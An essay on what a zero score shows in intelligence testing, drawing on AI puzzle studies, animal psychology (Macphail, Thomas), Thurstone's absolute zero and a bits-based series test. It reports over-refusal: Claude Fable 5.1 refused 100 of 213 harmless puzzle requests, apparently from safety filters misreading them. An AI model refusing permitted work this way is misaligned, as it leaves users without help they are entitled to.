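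Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, which mostly removes the problem of long answers, but the model still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. On River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, it easily solved those with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. There are far fewer ways to get five pairs across in the smaller boat, so a puzzle's size doesn't reliably indicate its difficulty.

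A different arrangement produced a perfect solution with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, asked a language model for one move at a time, showing it only the current position. They repeated each request until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, and discarded replies that showed signs of confusion, such as a faulty format. If the model is right with probability p and all its mistakes take the same form, the vote gives the right answer with probability

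1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

With p at 99%, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, so the whole solution would succeed only about a third of the time. A lead of four votes raises this to about 99%. Meyerson and colleagues found that fairly small models without extended reasoning were good enough. The models could therefore choose single moves well but could not keep choosing correctly through the whole solution on their own. Credit for finishing belongs to the whole system, since the researchers divided the task into steps and designed the voting.

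Later models also did better without this help. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 could still solve the Tower of Hanoi at a level where every other model in the study failed completely. *LEAD* (2026) has models state the position after each move so testers can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in keeping track of the disks.

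The Apple results are good evidence that the reasoning models of early 2025 became unreliable on long puzzles, but not that those models had no ability to reason. The puzzles also have no human baseline, and many people would make a mistake if they had to write down 255 moves without touching a disk.

### Macphail and the failures of animals

Psychologists who study animals have argued for much longer about what a score of zero shows. A pigeon may fail a test because it can't solve the problem, or because it sees the shapes poorly, finds the lever awkward or isn't hungry enough to try. Psychologists call these other causes contextual variables.

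Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated any difference in intelligence among vertebrates other than humans. He argued that psychologists should therefore assume, until someone showed otherwise, that a goldfish and a monkey are equally intelligent, and he called this assumption the null hypothesis. He thought that people are more intelligent because they have a special ability to acquire language.

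Research on serial reversal tasks shows why he was cautious. In these tasks, an animal learns which of two choices brings food, and then the experimenter repeatedly switches which one does. Rats usually get quicker at adjusting to the switches. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman reported that goldfish never did, which suggested that rats had a learning mechanism that goldfish lacked. Bitterman later withdrew the claim.

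The main objection to Macphail is that hardly anyone could meet his standard of proof. He would not accept a difference between species until experimenters had consistently reported that a species failed a task. Thomas, in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, called this unfair because journals rarely publish failures. A defender of the null hypothesis can also keep suggesting new contextual variables, since no experiment can rule out all of them.

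Thomas's solution was to test the same animal on an easier task with the same objects, movements and rewards. If it succeeds there and fails the harder task, poor sight or lack of hunger cannot explain the failure. In one of his studies, rats had to choose the odd one out of several objects, with five tries at each of 300 problems. They never did better than chance on the first try at a new problem, but they did on the second. Evidently the rats could tell the objects apart, could reach them and wanted the reward. They quickly learned which object brought food but showed no sign of understanding "the odd one out". A journal rejected the study, and the editor and one reviewer mentioned its negative result.

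Later reviews have moved away from Macphail's conclusion. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, agree with him that the intelligence of nonhuman vertebrates does not differ in kind, but argue that it differs in amount. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* uses studies of birds to argue that intelligence varies between species. Even if Macphail was wrong about goldfish, his warning about how to interpret a failure is still sound.

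AI systems also have contextual variables. Misreading a picture is like an animal's poor sight, an output limit is like an awkward lever, and a refusal or an early stop is like a lack of motivation. Thomas's method helps to rule these out. A model that solves the Tower of Hanoi with five disks has understood the rules and the answer format, so misunderstanding them cannot explain its failure with eight. Thomas allowed that an animal might be tired, and suggested checking by returning to an easier task. A long list of moves might affect a model similarly, so it was useful to ask Gemini for only a few moves at a time.

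Thomas's complaint about publishing applies much less to AI. Researchers readily publish the failures of AI systems, and some keep only the questions that models get wrong. A list of published failures may therefore make an AI system look less able than it is, whereas unpublished failures by animals could hide real differences between species.

### Thurstone's absolute zero

A claim that something has no intelligence also needs a scale on which zero means none, and IQ is not such a scale. In *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement* (1928), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to find a true zero. He put the test results of children of different ages on one scale and noticed that older children scored higher and differed more from one another. He reasoned that zero intelligence would be the point where these differences shrank to nothing, because there would be no intelligence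 left to vary.

Suppose that six-year-olds average 50 points with a standard deviation of 6, and twelve-year-olds average 100 with a standard deviation of 11. The standard deviation grows by 1 for every 10-point rise in the average, so it would reach zero at an average of −10. If that is the true zero, the two groups average 60 and 110 units above it. The older children then have about 1.8 times as much intelligence as the younger ones, although their raw average is twice as high. Thurstone used real test results to place the zero at a stage of development shortly before birth.

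The method's weakness is its assumption that no variation means no ability. Nearly everyone is born with ten fingers, but that lack of variation does not mean that nobody has any. Thurstone also had to extend a line far beyond the ages at which anyone could take the tests. Even if he found the right zero point for people, we could learn little from it about machines, which do not develop along the same line.

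### Random behaviour as zero

An agent that acts at random scores above zero on Legg and Hutter's original measure. The practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* corrects this. Each environment is a short computer program whose first bit determines whether all the rewards are reversed (+50 becomes −50). Legg and Veness ran each program both ways. A random agent gains as much in one version as it loses in the other, so its average is zero.

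An agent that ignores its rewards also scores zero, however skilled it is. A program that always plays chess to win would do well when wins are rewarded and badly when they are penalised, so the two results would cancel out. To score above zero, an agent has to notice whether wins are rewarded or penalised and adjust its play. Zero on this test therefore means that the agent does not use rewards to improve its behaviour. This is close to Chollet's claim that Deep Blue has skill without intelligence.

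Scores on this scale can also be negative, and a negative score can be a sign of intelligence with an unusual goal. An agent that worked out how to earn rewards and then avoided them would score below zero, although it would need about as much intelligence as one that sought them.

### Measuring difficulty and ability in bits

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, October 2026) presents a test with a scale in bits that starts at zero. The test is a new version of the C-test, a set of series questions that Hernández-Orallo and a colleague wrote in the 1990s. In one question, the test-taker has to continue the series "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro", which lists the Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy.

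He measures difficulty with the help of a small language model, called the reference model. The question is how much of a hint this model needs to continue the series correctly:

difficulty = −log₂(probability of the hint) + log₂(number of tokens used).

The reference model assigns the hint's probability, given the series. If a hint has a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the model then uses 256 tokens, the difficulty is 10 + 8 = 18 bits. Each extra bit doubles the time a systematic search for the answer could take. Some series need no hint, so their difficulty depends only on the number of tokens. Nobody has to solve a series to find its difficulty, because the designer starts from the rule. The test can therefore include series that are too hard for any current system.

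Another model invented the series, and filters removed the ambiguous ones. For example, "a, b, b, c, c" is ambiguous because the next letter could be "c", if each letter appears one more time than the last, or "d", if every letter after "a" appears twice. Of 151 candidates, 51 passed every check with the main reference model, Qwen3-14B.

Hernández-Orallo then gave the series to twelve language models. Each had three attempts to write the next five terms, and all five had to be right. The correlation between difficulty and success was −0.79, so models usually failed more often on the series that the formula rated as harder. Checking the series afterwards, he found that three of the 51 had a simpler continuation than the intended one. Without those three, the correlation was −0.84.

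A model's ability is the difficulty at which its fitted success rate falls to 50%. From the published curves, this is about 160 bits for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about 9 for OLMo-2-7B, a small open model. These figures depend partly on the reference model, so Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two others. The rankings of the twelve models had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. One reference model gave abilities about 1.46 times as large as another, much as a length is a larger number in feet than in metres. He compared the results from each pair of reference models and found no clear sign that their zeros were in different places. This is consistent with a ratio scale.

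The zero depends partly on an assumption. To fit each curve, Hernández-Orallo added artificial data points, twice as many as the real ones, in which every model succeeds at a difficulty of zero. This gives all the curves the same starting point, which makes the zeros more likely to agree. The two weakest models, whose abilities are close to zero on every version, also make agreement more likely. Without these models, the zeros still matched within the margin of error, but the margin was wider. He describes the result as an empirical check, not a proof.

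A system with no ability on this scale could not continue even a series that needs no hint. But the series are in English and draw on things such as Roman numerals, musical scales and the ranks of the British peerage. A mathematician who read no English would score about zero, and so would a chimpanzee. A score of zero therefore shows the absence of one kind of ability in a particular language and culture, not of intelligence in general. The test has also been used only on language models, so it does not yet show how they compare with people.

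Macphail's warning also applies to refusals. Without a backup model to take over, Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of 213 requests, possibly because safety filters mistook strange-looking series for attempts to misuse the model. It scored 86.1% with partial credit on the requests it answered. Counting every refusal as a failure would lower this to about 45%. The lower figure understates the model's ability, but the higher one probably overstates it, because the Anthropic models mostly refused the harder series. Hernández-Orallo counts refusals as failures, but notes that a refusal does not show that the model could not have solved the problem.

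### Which claims of zero intelligence hold up

Showing that a system scores zero on a particular test requires only the result, the number of tries and the test setup. Such claims became famous through the ARC puzzles and games, where earlier models scored zero or close to it, but the leading models now score 70% or more. A tester can always make a test on which a given system or person scores zero, by collecting questions that system or person gets wrong.

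Showing that a system completely lacks an ability takes more than a score of zero on one test. The system should fail easy versions of the task as well as hard ones, get no partial credit, and succeed at a simpler task with the same materials and answer format. It should also fail several different tests of the ability, since any one test may be faulty. A single clear success refutes the claim that the ability is absent, provided that luck, leaked answers and shortcuts cannot explain it.

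Evidence of this kind has refuted the claim that AI systems have no fluid intelligence. GPT-6.2 Astra could not have filled in thousands of cells correctly on unfamiliar puzzles by luck, and the ARC-AGI-3 games gave it no instructions to follow. A sceptic can still say that models have less fluid intelligence than people or use it less efficiently. Those are claims about amount, and testing them requires comparing models with people under similar conditions.

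Other abilities may really be absent, and how a system works is often better evidence of this than its score. If a model's parameters never change after training and its software keeps no notes, it cannot remember today's conversation tomorrow. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories. That score is correct for a model used this way, and an easier test would not raise it. Letting the model save notes and read them later would raise it, although people might then disagree about whether the model or the whole system remembers.

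Some sceptics accept the scores but say that AI systems lack the mechanism that makes behaviour intelligent. To support this, they need to say what that mechanism is and show that people have it and AI systems do not. If they claim that AI systems use a mechanism too simple to solve new problems, success on such problems can refute the claim. Language models have solved hidden ARC puzzles, for which no stored answer existed, so they do more than look up stored answers.

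Deutsch's claim is harder to test, because scores cannot refute it unless someone names a task that requires the ability to create explanations. Floridi's claim that statistical processing cannot amount to understanding has the same problem. Neither claim has been refuted, but there is little evidence for either. Looking inside a model could help, as when Mondorf and colleagues found similar activity for puzzles that required the same operation, but only if people first agree on what to look for.

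No score can refute the claim that the word "intelligent" does not apply to AI, because the dispute is about what kind of thing a model is, but evidence can make the claim more or less convincing. Farrell and colleagues expect an intelligent agent to revise its beliefs. A system that works out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game by trial and error does this to some extent, which makes it less like a library catalogue. Playing the game does not show that the system sets its own goals, because the tester decided that it should play.

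### What follows from a difference in kind

If AI differs from human intelligence in kind, it does not follow that AI has less intelligence or none, though people often mean this when they say the two differ in kind. Bats steer by echo, but that does not make them worse fliers than birds.

Macphail described how a pattern of results could help to distinguish the two sorts of difference. If one species is worse than another at some problems but just as good at others, the problems it does worse on may require a mechanism that it lacks or has less of. If it is slower at every problem but eventually solves them all, the difference is more likely to be one of amount. The best AI models fit the first pattern better, since they outperform most people at mathematics but make mistakes when counting objects in pictures.

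But this reasoning works only if the two species share some mechanisms. Macphail pointed out that if they solve every problem in different ways, the problems that only one of them can solve may have nothing in common. The same may be true of people and AI systems. Miscounting mugs and losing track of disks might reflect two unrelated weaknesses in AI models, even if a person who made both mistakes would simply seem careless.

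A difference in kind need not be permanent. Developers can add a memory or a better way of processing pictures, and the difference may then become one of amount. Until they do, it is fair to say that the system lacks the ability entirely, but this does not describe its other abilities.
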